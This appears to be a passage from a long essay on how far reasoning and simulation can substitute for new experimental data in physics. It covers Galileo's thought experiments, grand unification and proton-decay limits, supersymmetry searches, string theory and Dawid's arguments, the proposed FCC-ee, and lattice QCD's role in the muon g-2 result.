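Even so, Gorelik is right that ideas were scarcer than data. Galileo dismissed attraction at a distance as occult. Kepler accepted it and used it to explain the tides, but apparently never thought of applying it to the planets' orbits, according to *Galileo (1564-1642) and Kepler (1571-1630)* (2016). Kepler's law relating the planets' periods to their distances, published in 1619, implies an inverse-square force for circular orbits, but nobody drew this conclusion for almost fifty years. Galileo also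 recorded Neptune as a star in his notebooks in 1612, more than two centuries before Le Verrier predicted the planet.

These examples make it quite plausible that today's data contain undiscovered physics, but we can't infer from them how much, because Gorelik knew which law he was looking for. A reasoner in 1611 would have had to try many other patterns in the same numbers, and some would have fitted by chance.

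### What thought experiments can establish

Galileo's best-known argument about falling bodies seems to need no data. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. This contradiction seems to prove that all bodies fall at the same rate.

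The philosopher James Robert Brown believes that in a few cases like this one the mind grasps a law of nature directly, much as some philosophers think mathematicians grasp truths about numbers. Norton holds instead that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, and that whatever they teach us about the world was already in their premises, which came from experience. If Brown is right, some physical knowledge can be gained without observation. On Norton's view, a machine that reasons well can do everything a thought experiment does, but its conclusions about the world cannot contain more than the evidence it started with.

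Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones supports Norton's view. In an electric field, a body's acceleration depends on its charge divided by its mass. If we tie together two bodies that accelerate at different rates, the pair accelerates at a rate in between, without any contradiction. Gravity could have worked the same way, with gold falling faster than wood. Galileo's argument excludes this only if we assume that a body's weight is the only property that could affect how fast it falls, and Newton had to test that assumption with pendulums.

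Thought experiments can also lead to conflicting conclusions. Water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides, and Newton concluded that it was rotating relative to space itself. Ernst Mach held that it was rotating relative to the other matter in the universe. If each conclusion came from direct insight, we would need some way to tell whose insight was faulty. Brown can answer that we sometimes see things wrongly but still learn by looking. But we correct those mistakes by looking again, which for the bucket would mean doing an experiment.

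Einstein's thought experiments drew on evidence too. At sixteen he imagined chasing a beam of light until it stood still beside him. He objected that nobody had ever seen a frozen wave of light and that Maxwell's equations did not allow one. Norton suggests that this later helped him reject the theory that light's speed depends on the speed of its source. Einstein also imagined an accelerating box whose occupant could not distinguish acceleration from gravity, which depended on the measured fact that all bodies fall at the same rate. If Eötvös had found that gold falls faster than wood, the occupant could have dropped one of each to tell whether the box was accelerating or resting on a planet.

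## Fundamental physics when new data are scarce

Einstein had nearly all the evidence he needed before he started. Particle theorists since the mid-1970s may not have had the evidence they need, and their experience is the closest thing we have to a test of how far able people get when new data are scarce. The Standard Model took its present form around then. Accelerators have since found every particle it required, ending with the Higgs boson in 2012, but almost nothing that contradicts it. Thousands of theorists have spent those fifty years trying to work out what lies beyond the model.

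Physicists know that the Standard Model of particle physics is incomplete. It leaves out gravity, and CERN's *Future Circular Collider*, a web page on the accelerator that Europe's particle physics laboratory hopes to build next, lists other gaps. Nobody knows what dark matter is or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and neutrinos have mass, which the original model did not allow.

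### The energy gap

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27 km ring near Geneva, collides protons at up to 13,600 GeV (billion electronvolts). Theorists expect quantum effects in gravity to become strong near the *Planck energy*, √(ħc⁵/G), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, or roughly 10¹⁵ times the energy of an LHC collision. The energy a ring can reach with magnets of a given strength is proportional to its circumference, so a ring with the LHC's magnets would have to be about 2,500 light years around to reach the Planck energy.

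At energies E below the Planck energy E_P, quantum effects of gravity typically scale as (E/E_P)². In an LHC collision, they are about one part in 10³⁰, which is too small for any detector to measure.

Nature sometimes amplifies a tiny effect, though. In some models of quantum gravity, light slows down by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected a 31 GeV photon from a gamma-ray burst about seven billion light years away. The predicted slowing is under three parts in 10¹⁸, but over that distance it adds up to a delay of more than half a second. The photon arrived less than a second after the burst began, which nearly ruled out the effect, and a brighter burst in 2022 allowed astronomers to exclude an effect ten times smaller. But many theories of quantum gravity predict no slowing, so these observations could not test them.

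### Grand unification and the proton

*Grand unified theories* also predict a tiny effect that physicists can amplify. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest of them, called SU(5) after its symmetry group. It treats electromagnetism and the weak and strong forces as one force that splits into three at low energies, and it puts quarks, the particles inside protons, into the same families as electrons and neutrinos. This explains why a proton's charge exactly balances an electron's, which the Standard Model leaves as a coincidence. But SU(5) requires a new particle, the X boson, that can turn quarks into particles such as the positron, the electron's antiparticle. Protons should therefore occasionally decay, usually into a positron and a particle called a pion.

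The proton's expected lifetime grows as the fourth power of the X boson's mass. According to Hisano's *Proton Decay in SUSY GUTs* (2022), theorists estimated this mass at around 10¹⁴ GeV by extrapolating the measured strengths of the three forces to high energies, and predicted a lifetime of about 10³⁰ years. Estimates varied because the measurements were still rough. *Baryon Number Violation* (2013) mentions predictions as short as 10²⁹ years, and *Search for Proton Decay via p→νK+* (2014) gives 10³¹ years, uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

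A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3.3 × 10³² protons. If protons lived for 10³⁰ years on average, more than three hundred of these would decay every year. In the 1980s experimenters in the United States and Japan filled underground tanks with thousands of tonnes of water, lined them with light detectors and saw no convincing decays. By about 1986 physicists considered the simplest version of SU(5) excluded.

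The limit is now much stronger. Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0*, used Super-Kamiokande, a tank in a Japanese mine that holds 50,000 tonnes of water. Their lower limit follows from a short calculation:

1. Their data amount to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year, or 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons for a year each.
2. The detector recognises about 38 per cent of decays, according to *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects on proton decay searches* (2026), so the useful figure is 5.7 × 10³⁴ proton-years.
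3. They found no decays into a positron and a pion. If they should have seen 2.3 on average, the chance of seeing none would have been e^−2.3, or 10 per cent.
4. Dividing 5.7 × 10³⁴ by 2.3 gives about 2.5 × 10³⁴ years. With a shorter lifetime than that, they would have had a better than 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one decay.

The published limit on the proton's lifetime is 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026) converts this into a minimum mass of 7 × 10¹⁵ GeV for the X boson, half a trillion times the energy of an LHC collision. A tank of water can therefore test ideas about energies that no accelerator will ever reach. Further progress is slow, however, because the lifetime grows as the fourth power of the X boson's mass. A search sensitive to lifetimes five times longer extends the energy reach by a factor of only 1.5,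 according to *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026).

The SU(5) grand unified theory was consistent, elegant and compatible with everything known in 1974. Better reasoning would probably have made it look more attractive, and it took an experiment to show that its simplest version is false.

### Supersymmetry

*Supersymmetry* gives every known particle a partner. Quarks have squarks, for example, and gluons, which carry the strong force, have gluinos. The theory appealed to physicists mainly because it could explain why the Higgs boson is so light. Quantum corrections tend to raise the Higgs boson's mass towards the highest energies in a theory, and the partners' corrections cancel them. For the cancellation to work without delicate adjustments, the partners should not be much heavier than about 1,000 GeV, or 1 TeV.

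Existing data also gave supersymmetry some support. Write α₁, α₂ and α₃ for the strengths of the three forces, with the strong force last. Each 1/α changes in a straight line with the logarithm of the energy, at a rate that depends on which particles exist. If the three lines meet at one point, those rates determine the ratio

(1/α₂ − 1/α₃) / (1/α₁ − 1/α₂).

Precise measurements in the 1990s put the ratio at about 0.72. To a first approximation, the Standard Model's particles would require 0.53, and adding their superpartners changes this to 5/7, or 0.71. The agreement is impressive, but it involves only one number. If the ratio could have been anything between 0 and 1, and the theory is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, a match within that uncertainty would happen by chance about one time in seventeen, so it provides about four bits of evidence.

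With superpartners, the strengths of the three forces meet at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV, which makes the X boson heavier and proton decay into a positron and a pion too rare for existing experiments to detect. But superpartners also let a proton decay into a kaon and an antineutrino, and Super-Kamiokande has looked for that decay too.

| Theory | Decay products | Predicted lifetime (years) | Measured lower limit (years) |
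|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest SU(5) | Positron and pion | 10²⁹ to 10³² | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |
| Simplest supersymmetric SU(5), superpartners below about 1 TeV | Kaon and antineutrino | Under 10³² | 6.6 × 10³³ |
| The same theory | Positron and pion | 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

*Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* argued that the theory would fail even if many of the superpartners were very heavy. Hisano has nevertheless revived it by assuming squark masses of 100 to 1,000 TeV. In his account, the proton's lifetime for decay into a kaon grows with the square of the superpartners' masses, so it is ten thousand times longer if they are a hundred times heavier. However, the Higgs boson's mass then needs delicate adjustment again. In *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*, Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026) still describe the simplest versions of SU(5), with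 and without supersymmetry, as ruled out, and note that more elaborate theories predict lifetimes beyond current limits.

Hisano recalls that at a 2002 meeting, Masatoshi Koshiba, who had led the Kamiokande experiment, asked theorists why they were still studying unification and supersymmetry, "which have been already excluded". Koshiba was too harsh, since experiments had excluded only particular versions of these theories. But if theorists can adjust a theory to fit each new limit by assuming heavier particles, consistency with those limits adds little support for the theory.

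Experiments at the LHC have searched for superpartners directly. Two gluinos made in a collision should decay into sprays of ordinary particles and two copies of the lightest superpartner, which would leave the detector unseen. Experimenters therefore look for collisions in which the momentum of the visible particles does not balance. *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) excludes gluinos below 2.25 TeV and squarks up to 1.7 TeV in the scenarios tested. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), which reviews results from another LHC detector, gives limits of up to 2.35 TeV for gluinos. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026) reports no significant excess of events in more recent searches either.

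These exclusions depend on assumptions. *Impact of quark flavor violating SUSY on h(125) decays* (2025) points out that the gluino limit disappears if the lightest neutralino, the usual candidate for the unseen particle, is heavier than 1.55 TeV. Little energy would then be left for the visible particles. The standard assumptions can also make limits too weak. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) finds that dropping the assumption of extremely heavy gluinos raises the predicted number of squarks produced in collisions, so the same data exclude heavier squarks.

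Even so, the searches contradicted what many theorists had expected. Before the LHC started, according to Hisano, people guessed that squarks might be found before the Higgs boson. That expectation came from a judgement about which theories look natural, and an AI trained in 2007 on physicists' papers would probably have shared it.

### String theory

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations would look like different particles, and one of them has the properties of the *graviton*, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. The theory therefore combines gravity with quantum mechanics, which is its main attraction. It also requires nine dimensions of space, six of which must be curled up too small to notice.

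String theory has been very fruitful in mathematics. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three colleagues used it to count the curves that fit on a particular six-dimensional shape. Mathematicians already knew that the shape contains 2,875 straight lines and 609,250 curves of the next simplest kind. For the kind after that, the physicists got 317,206,375, while the mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, using a computer program, got 2,682,549,425. Ellingsrud and Strømme then found an error in their program, and correcting it gave the physicists' number. In physics, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the string states of a special type of black hole in 1996 and obtained the entropy that Stephen Hawking and Jacob Bekenstein had derived by other means.

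An AI could make discoveries like these in a data centre. They show that the mathematics is consistent, but several consistent theories could pass such checks when only one describes nature. For example, nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so Strominger and Vafa matched one calculation of it with another.

To make predictions from string theory, physicists need to know how its extra dimensions curl up. Each way of curling them up is a solution of the theory, with different particles and constants. A common estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, and in 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated 10^272,000 from a single shape. Suppose physicists knew each of the Standard Model's nineteen or so constants to ten digits, far better than they know most of them, and the tiny cosmological constant added another 120 digits. If 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions had constants scattered at random, about 10¹⁹⁰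 would still match every measurement.

Some theorists suspect that most of these solutions are inconsistent, which could leave far fewer. Nobody has found one that reproduces the Standard Model in full, and the search for one may be very slow even for a machine. In 2006 Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed that, in a simplified model, finding a solution with a small enough cosmological constant is NP-hard, like the worst cases of the route puzzle.

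No available experiment could decide whether string theory is right. Its most distinctive predictions concern collisions near the Planck energy. It seems to need supersymmetry, but not at any particular energy, so the absence of supersymmetric particles in the LHC's results does not refute it.

### Judging theories without new data

Many physicists trust string theory anyway, and the philosopher Richard Dawid defended them in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He thinks that three kinds of argument can support a theory before anyone tests it:

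- People have searched hard for alternatives and found none, which suggests that few exist.
- Earlier theories that physicists reached in the same way, such as the Standard Model, later passed their tests.
- The theory explains things it was not designed to explain.

Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger put the argument from missing alternatives into Bayesian form in 2015. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a theory is equally likely to have one serious rival or a thousand, and each candidate is equally likely to be true. The theory then has about a 25 per cent chance of being true. If theorists would fail to find a rival 80 per cent of the time when there is one, but only 20 per cent of the time when there are a thousand, their failure raises the theory's chance to 40 per cent. If they would fail equally often in both cases, because the rivals are beyond human imagination,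 their failure leaves the theory's chance at about 25 per cent.

A more capable theorist would make this argument more informative. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of finding a rival when a thousand existed, finding none could raise the theory's chance to 49 per cent. But the AI might well find some, which would give physicists less reason to believe the theory than before.

In December 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in *Nature* that a theory has to be testable to count as science, and they objected to relaxing this requirement for theories like string theory. They worried that doing so would damage public trust at a time when people were already questioning climate science and evolution. Dawid replied that his arguments do not replace experiments. These arguments rest partly on the observed record of earlier theories, and physicists can use them to judge how much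 to trust a theory while waiting for experiments. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that insisting on falsifiability is too crude, because scientists judge theories by how well they account for the data overall.

Part of the dispute is about the word "confirmation". To a Bayesian, anything that makes a theory even slightly more probable confirms it. Most physicists use the word for theories that have passed decisive tests. Carlo Rovelli, who works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, has criticised Dawid for blurring the two meanings. The existence of loop quantum gravity also makes it harder to claim that string theory has no alternatives.

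The remaining disagreement is about how strong Dawid's arguments are, which the record of particle theory can help to judge. In 1974 SU(5) would have done well on all of his arguments. It uses the smallest suitable symmetry group, came from the same tradition as the Standard Model and explained the balance of electric charges. Supersymmetry at accessible energies and the Higgs boson would also have done well. Of the three, experiments have confirmed only the Higgs boson. One success in three is much better than a random guess, but far too low a rate to justify accepting a theory without testing it.

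### Whether missing data explain the slow progress

Particle physicists did get some new data. Detectors built to look for proton decay detected neutrinos from an exploding star in 1987, and in 1998 Super-Kamiokande showed that neutrinos change from one type to another, which they can do only if they have mass. Cosmologists mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang and discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. These results haven't shown which deeper theory is right, because many theories can accommodate them.

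Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, offers a rough comparison. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shoucheng Zhang predicted that a thin layer of mercury telluride would conduct electricity along its edges but not through its interior. Experimenters in Würzburg confirmed this the following year. Theorists in that field can often learn within a year or two whether they are right, and they have had many successes over the same fifty years. But they also start from known laws, so their problems may be easier.

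Some problems in particle physics have stayed unsolved despite good data. The top quark is about 340,000 times as heavy as the electron, and physicists have known this for about thirty years but still can't explain it. If the pattern of masses has an explanation, finding it could well take a new idea rather than more data. The masses may also be accidents, as they would be if string theory's many solutions were all equally good.

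Human habits may also have slowed progress. The physicists Lee Smolin and Sabine Hossenfelder have argued that too many of their colleagues pursued the same few programmes. Thousands of theorists with similar training and tastes do not amount to thousands of independent attempts, and copies of one AI model might be even more alike. The slow progress since the 1970s is therefore good evidence that adding more theorists of the usual kind brings rapidly diminishing returns without new data, but weaker evidence about a theorist who thinks of things that people do not.

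### The next collider

On 22 May 2026, CERN (2026) announced that its Council had updated the European Strategy for Particle Physics, and that the preferred successor to the LHC is the FCC-ee, which would collide electrons with positrons. The Council has not yet approved the FCC-ee and plans to decide by 2028. The LHC is due to stop in 2041.

The new machine would occupy a 91 km tunnel under France and Switzerland and cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Construction would begin in the early 2030s, with the first collisions in the late 2040s. Scientific American reports that CERN could pay for 65 per cent from its existing budget, which leaves more than 5 billion francs to raise. Private donors have pledged 860 million euros. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has questioned whether the project is affordable, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026). The fallback is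 a reduced version of the machine, which would be about 15 per cent cheaper according to CERN Courier's *European Strategy Group recommends FCC-ee* (2026).

The FCC-ee would collide particles at far lower energies than the LHC but measure them much more precisely. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that it is expected to produce 6 × 10¹² Z bosons, which carry the weak force, over fifteen years. CERN's previous electron–positron collider produced about 17 million. Having about 350,000 times as many would shrink random errors by a factor of about 600. The effect of a heavy unknown particle typically falls with the square of its mass, so if other errors shrank as much, the FCC-ee could detect the effects of particles up to about 24 times heavier than its predecessor could.

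To reach higher energies, CERN would later put a 100 TeV proton collider in the same tunnel, though this would still fall short of the Planck energy by a factor of 10¹⁴. CERN's *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* (2025) gives the 2070s as its start date. Long timetables are normal for colliders. Physicists made the case for the LHC in 1984, and it started in 2008. AI might speed up the design of the next collider, but CERN has set aside 2033 to 2040 for civil engineering alone.

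Data on proton decay should come sooner. Hyper-Kamiokande, with more than eight times the sensitive mass of Super-Kamiokande, is due to start in 2028. After ten years it should be sensitive to proton lifetimes of about 10³⁵ years, which only just reaches the range that supersymmetric SU(5) predicts for decay into a positron and a pion.

### Table-top tests of quantum gravity

Physicists may be able to learn something about quantum gravity without an accelerator. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed testing whether gravity can *entangle* two objects, meaning link their quantum states so that neither has a complete description of its own. In Bose's version, the experiment would go as follows:

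1. Take two diamonds of about 10⁻¹⁴ kg, each about two micrometres across, and put each into a superposition, a quantum state that combines two positions.
2. Let them fall side by side for a few seconds. Gravity pulls harder between the positions that are closer together, which shifts that part of the quantum state by a phase of about Gm²t/ħd, where m is each diamond's mass, t is the time and d is the distance between them.
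3. Measure both diamonds, repeat many times and check the results for entanglement.

At a distance of 0.2 mm, the phase reaches about 0.8 radians after 2.5 seconds, which is large enough to detect. Under fairly general assumptions, a purely classical field cannot entangle two objects, so detecting entanglement would be evidence that gravity is quantum. In 2025 Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl disputed this in *Nature*, arguing that classical gravity could also produce some entanglement when matter is treated as fully quantum. Jonathan Oppenheim has proposed a theory in which gravity stays classical but fluctuates at random, and very precise weighing could test it.

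The diamonds will be hard to prepare. The heaviest objects that experimenters have put into a comparable superposition are clusters of several thousand sodium atoms, which are tens of millions of times lighter than the diamonds. Experimenters would also have to keep electric and magnetic forces between the diamonds weaker than the gravity between them.

The idea needed no new data. Feynman described a similar thought experiment at a conference in 1957, sixty years before anyone worked out a practical version, so a better theorist could have let experimenters start much earlier. But even a clear positive result would not help physicists choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, because they expect entanglement under both.

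## Whether simulated experiments can replace physical ones

Physicists can run simulations while they wait for new data, and an AI in a data centre could run as many as its hardware allowed. If simulated experiments were as good as real ones, the long wait for new colliders would matter much less.

### How a simulation works

The pendulum formula T = 2π√(L/g) holds only for small swings. For larger ones, the pendulum's angle θ from the vertical has an acceleration of −(g/L) sin θ, and no simple formula gives the swing time. A programmer can calculate it as follows:

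1. Choose the starting conditions, such as a one-metre pendulum released from rest at 90°.
2. Use the law to calculate the acceleration at that angle.
3. Pretend that the speed and the acceleration both stay constant for a hundredth of a second, and work out the new angle and the new speed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pendulum returns.

With short enough time steps, the answer is about 18 per cent longer than the formula gives. Step 3 is an approximation that causes its own errors. With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a simulated pendulum making small swings gains about 10 per cent in energy every second, which no real pendulum does. Programmers catch such errors by checking that the energy stays constant and shortening the time steps until the answer stops changing.

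Neither check can reveal a mistake in the law. This program assumes that a pendulum's weight is proportional to its mass, so simulated gold and wood will swing together however real gold and wood behave. Newton would have learned nothing by comparing the simulated pendulums. A simulation of Wu's cobalt-60, written in 1956 with the laws most physicists then accepted, would have sent equal numbers of electrons in both directions. Simulations test what follows from assumed laws, but testing the laws themselves requires comparing the output with a measurement.

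Physicists and AIs can still learn a great deal from simulations because they do not know everything that follows from the laws they already accept. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would not need simulations, since it has unlimited computing time and has already run every program.

### Discoveries made by simulation

In the early 1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used one of the first electronic computers, at Los Alamos, to simulate a chain of weights joined by springs. If a spring's force is exactly proportional to how far it stretches, each pattern of vibration keeps its energy forever. They made the force depart slightly from this rule and started with all the energy in the pattern with the longest wavelength. They expected the energy to spread until every pattern had an equal share, as statistical physics assumes heat does. Instead, it spread to a few patterns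 and then almost all of it returned to the first.

Nobody had a good explanation until 1965, when Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal simulated a related equation and saw pulses that passed through one another and kept their shape. They called the pulses *solitons*, and in 1980 experimenters sent solitons of light down an optical fibre. The behaviour of the chain follows from Newton's laws of motion, so in principle someone could have worked it out in 1700. But the original runs could mislead, because much longer simulations indicate that the energy does eventually spread.

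Some consequences of general relativity took even longer to work out. Einstein's equations have no known exact solution for two black holes orbiting each other, and physicists began trying to simulate such a pair in 1964. For four decades their programs broke down early because small errors grew uncontrollably. In 2005 Frans Pretorius rewrote the equations in a form that suppresses those errors and simulated two black holes through their final orbit and merger. Two other groups succeeded within months using a different method. Faster computers helped, but the remaining obstacle was largely mathematical, so a better theorist could have overcome it sooner.

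The simulations soon gave surprising results. In 2007 several groups found that if the black holes' spins point in certain directions, the merged black hole can recoil at thousands of kilometres per second, fast enough to escape its galaxy. Earlier estimates for black holes without spin were hundreds of kilometres per second at most.

In September 2015 the LIGO detectors recorded a gravitational wave lasting about a fifth of a second. By comparing it with simulated waves, physicists inferred that black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses had merged into one of 62 and radiated the remaining three solar masses as gravitational waves. When they subtracted the best-fitting simulated wave from the signal, only noise remained. This match supported general relativity in very strong gravity. Simulations alone could not have done so, because they were based on Einstein's equations and would all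 have been wrong in the same way if those equations failed near black holes.

### The muon's magnetism

In one recent case, physicists used a simulation for a task they had previously done with experiments. The muon is 207 times heavier than the electron and acts as a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number called g. Dirac's equation gives g = 2, but interactions with particles that briefly appear in the surrounding vacuum raise it slightly. The *anomaly*, a = (g − 2)/2, measures this increase. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a gap between the calculated and measured anomalies would be evidence of new physics. The muon is about 40,000 times as sensitive to many such particles as the electron.

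Experimenters at Fermilab measured the anomaly by storing muons in a magnetic ring 14 metres across. If g were exactly 2, a muon's spin would turn at the same rate as the muon circles the ring. It turns slightly faster, by an amount proportional to the anomaly. Because muon decay violates parity, the most energetic positrons tend to fly out in the direction of the muon's spin, so the number reaching the detectors rises and falls as the spin turns. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result, which has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Physicists outside the team kept the exact frequency of the experiment's clock secret until the analysis was complete, so nobody could steer the result towards a preferred value.

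The calculated value comes from the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, a collaboration of theorists and experimenters. It published one prediction in 2020 and another in 2025, in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues). The table gives both in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| Contribution | 2020 prediction | 2025 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.9 ± 0.1 | 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2 |
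| Weak force and Higgs boson | 153.6 ± 1.0 | 154.4 ± 0.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarisation | 6,845 ± 40 | 7,045 ± 61 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 92 ± 18 | 115.5 ± 9.9 |
| Total | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Measured value (2025 world average) | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |

The 2020 prediction is 262 below the measured value, a gap of nearly six standard deviations. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five. The 2025 prediction is only 38 below, with a combined uncertainty of 63, so the evidence for new particles has disappeared.

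Almost all of the change comes from *hadronic vacuum polarisation*, in which a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and gluons. The strong force is too strong at these energies for the usual pen-and-paper methods, so physicists have two other ways to find the size of the effect. One is to measure how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks at each energy, then convert the results with a known formula. Collisions that produce two pions account for 73 per cent of the total.

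The other way is a simulation called *lattice QCD*, which replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. It generates many random samples of the quark and gluon fields, with probabilities set by the theory of the strong force, and averages over them. Physicists repeat this on finer and finer grids and extrapolate the results to zero spacing.

In 2020 the Theory Initiative relied on the collision data, because the data's uncertainty for the main part of the effect was 40, while the lattice result's was 184. A lattice calculation from the same year put that part at 7,075, compared with 6,931 from the collision data. Later, the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk found more pion pairs than any previous experiment had. Aliberti and colleagues concluded that the collision experiments now disagreed too badly to average, and they used the lattice value of 7,132 ± 61 instead. If that value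 is right, the uncertainty of 40 given for the collision data in 2020 was far too small.

Lattice calculations still need measurements. Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%*, had to fix five parameters of the theory, partly from the measured decay rate of the pion. For long time intervals, where the lattice calculation is too noisy and the experiments agree with one another, they used collision data, which supplied just under 5 per cent of their answer. Their result, 7,151 ± 34, brings the predicted anomaly within half a standard deviation of the measured one. Davies, Kronfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Utility of a hybrid approach to the hadronic vacuum polarisation contribution* that the total should not depend on where such a calculation switches from lattice to data, so varying that point checks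 both.

Confidence in lattice calculations comes mainly from agreement between groups. The 2025 prediction draws on seventeen papers from eight collaborations, and many groups hide their results from themselves until they finish the analysis. Such agreement is good evidence against programming mistakes, but weaker evidence against errors the groups might share, since they all simulate the same theory.

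The disagreement with older collision data persists. For one intermediate range of times, the result from Boccaletti and colleagues differs by 6.2 standard deviations from the value implied by KLOE, an experiment in Italy, by 3.5 from BaBar in California, and by only 1.3 from CMD-3. For a smaller, higher-order part of the effect, *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 4.6 standard deviations from collision data that exclude CMD-3.

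New evidence has since come from BaBar, which stopped recording collisions in 2008. Its first analysis used about half of the data and identified pions and muons one by one. Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026), in *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section*, used all of the data and separated the two statistically by the angles at which they emerge. Pions, which have no spin, tend to emerge at right angles to a reference direction, in numbers proportional to sin²θ, while fast muons follow 1 + cos²θ. The new analysis finds about 2 per cent more pion pairs than the old one near the main peak. It agrees with CMD-3 and the lattice, but differs from KLOE by 4.2 standard deviations and from a Chinese experiment, BESIII, by 3.0. An AI with BaBar's records could have done this work without new collisions.

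A faulty simulation may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Several experiments use a program called Phokhara to estimate how often the colliding particles emit extra photons. BaBar measured these photons and found that the program's prediction for one common type was about 25 per cent too high. Lees and colleagues note that this error raises questions about experiments such as KLOE that rely heavily on the program, but has little effect on their own method.

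So the lattice calculation replaced one set of measurements, but it could not replace Fermilab's, because it assumes that the Standard Model is correct. It would have given the same number even if an unknown particle had been changing the muon's magnetism. The prediction's uncertainty is now about four times the measurement's. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing them fourfold takes sixteen times as many samples, and reducing other errors requires finer grids. Better algorithms could speed up this work without any new data.

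### Systems too large to simulate exactly

Quantum mechanics makes many simulations infeasible. If each particle in a system has two possible states, as an electron's spin does, a complete description of N particles needs one number for every combination of states, or 2ᴺ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, describing 50 particles takes about 18 petabytes, and every extra particle doubles this. Describing 300 particles would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

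Physicists can often avoid the full description. In many cold, chain-like systems, each particle has strong quantum links only to nearby ones, and methods that exploit this need far fewer numbers. Random sampling, as in lattice QCD, also avoids the full description, but it works well only if every sample has a positive weight. For the dense matter inside a neutron star, the weights vary in sign and nearly cancel, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. In 2005 Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese showed that a general solution to this problem would also solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Lattice QCD can therefore give the muon's vacuum polarisation to half a per cent but reveal little directly about the core of a neutron star, although the same theory governs both. Models of the copper-oxide superconductors, which still have no agreed theory, have the same cancellation problem.

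Most simulations of ordinary materials use *density functional theory*, which tracks only the density of electrons at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density is enough, in principle, to determine a material's lowest energy. But their proof does not give the formula for calculating the energy from the density, so simulations use approximations. Standard approximations give about half the measured value for the energy needed to free an electron in silicon. They also predict that the parent compound of the first copper-oxide superconductors is a metal, when it is an insulator.

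Small errors can matter a lot in chemistry because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules have to cross. An error of 0.2 electronvolts in the barrier, which is not unusual for these methods, changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of more than 2,000. A chemist who wants to know whether a reaction takes a second or an hour may do better to run the experiment.

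### Chaos and starting conditions

A simulation with perfect laws and unlimited computing power can still fail because nobody knows the starting conditions well enough. In a *chaotic* system, small differences in starting conditions grow exponentially. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after a hundred million. Measuring the position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten million years.

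Simulations can instead estimate how likely each outcome is. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated about five billion years of the solar system's future 2,501 times, shifting Mercury's starting position by less than a millimetre from one run to the next. In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or fall into the Sun. When they left out general relativity, this happened in more than half of the runs. General relativity makes only a small correction to Mercury's orbit, but without it an astronomer using the same method would have wrongly concluded that the planet would probably not survive.

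### Surrogate models

A *surrogate model* is a neural network trained to imitate a simulation or a data set with less computation. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, far faster than a conventional forecast on a supercomputer. Physicists who study black holes similarly fit models to many full simulations of mergers. Each simulation can take weeks or months, while a fitted model calculates the gravitational wave in less than a second.

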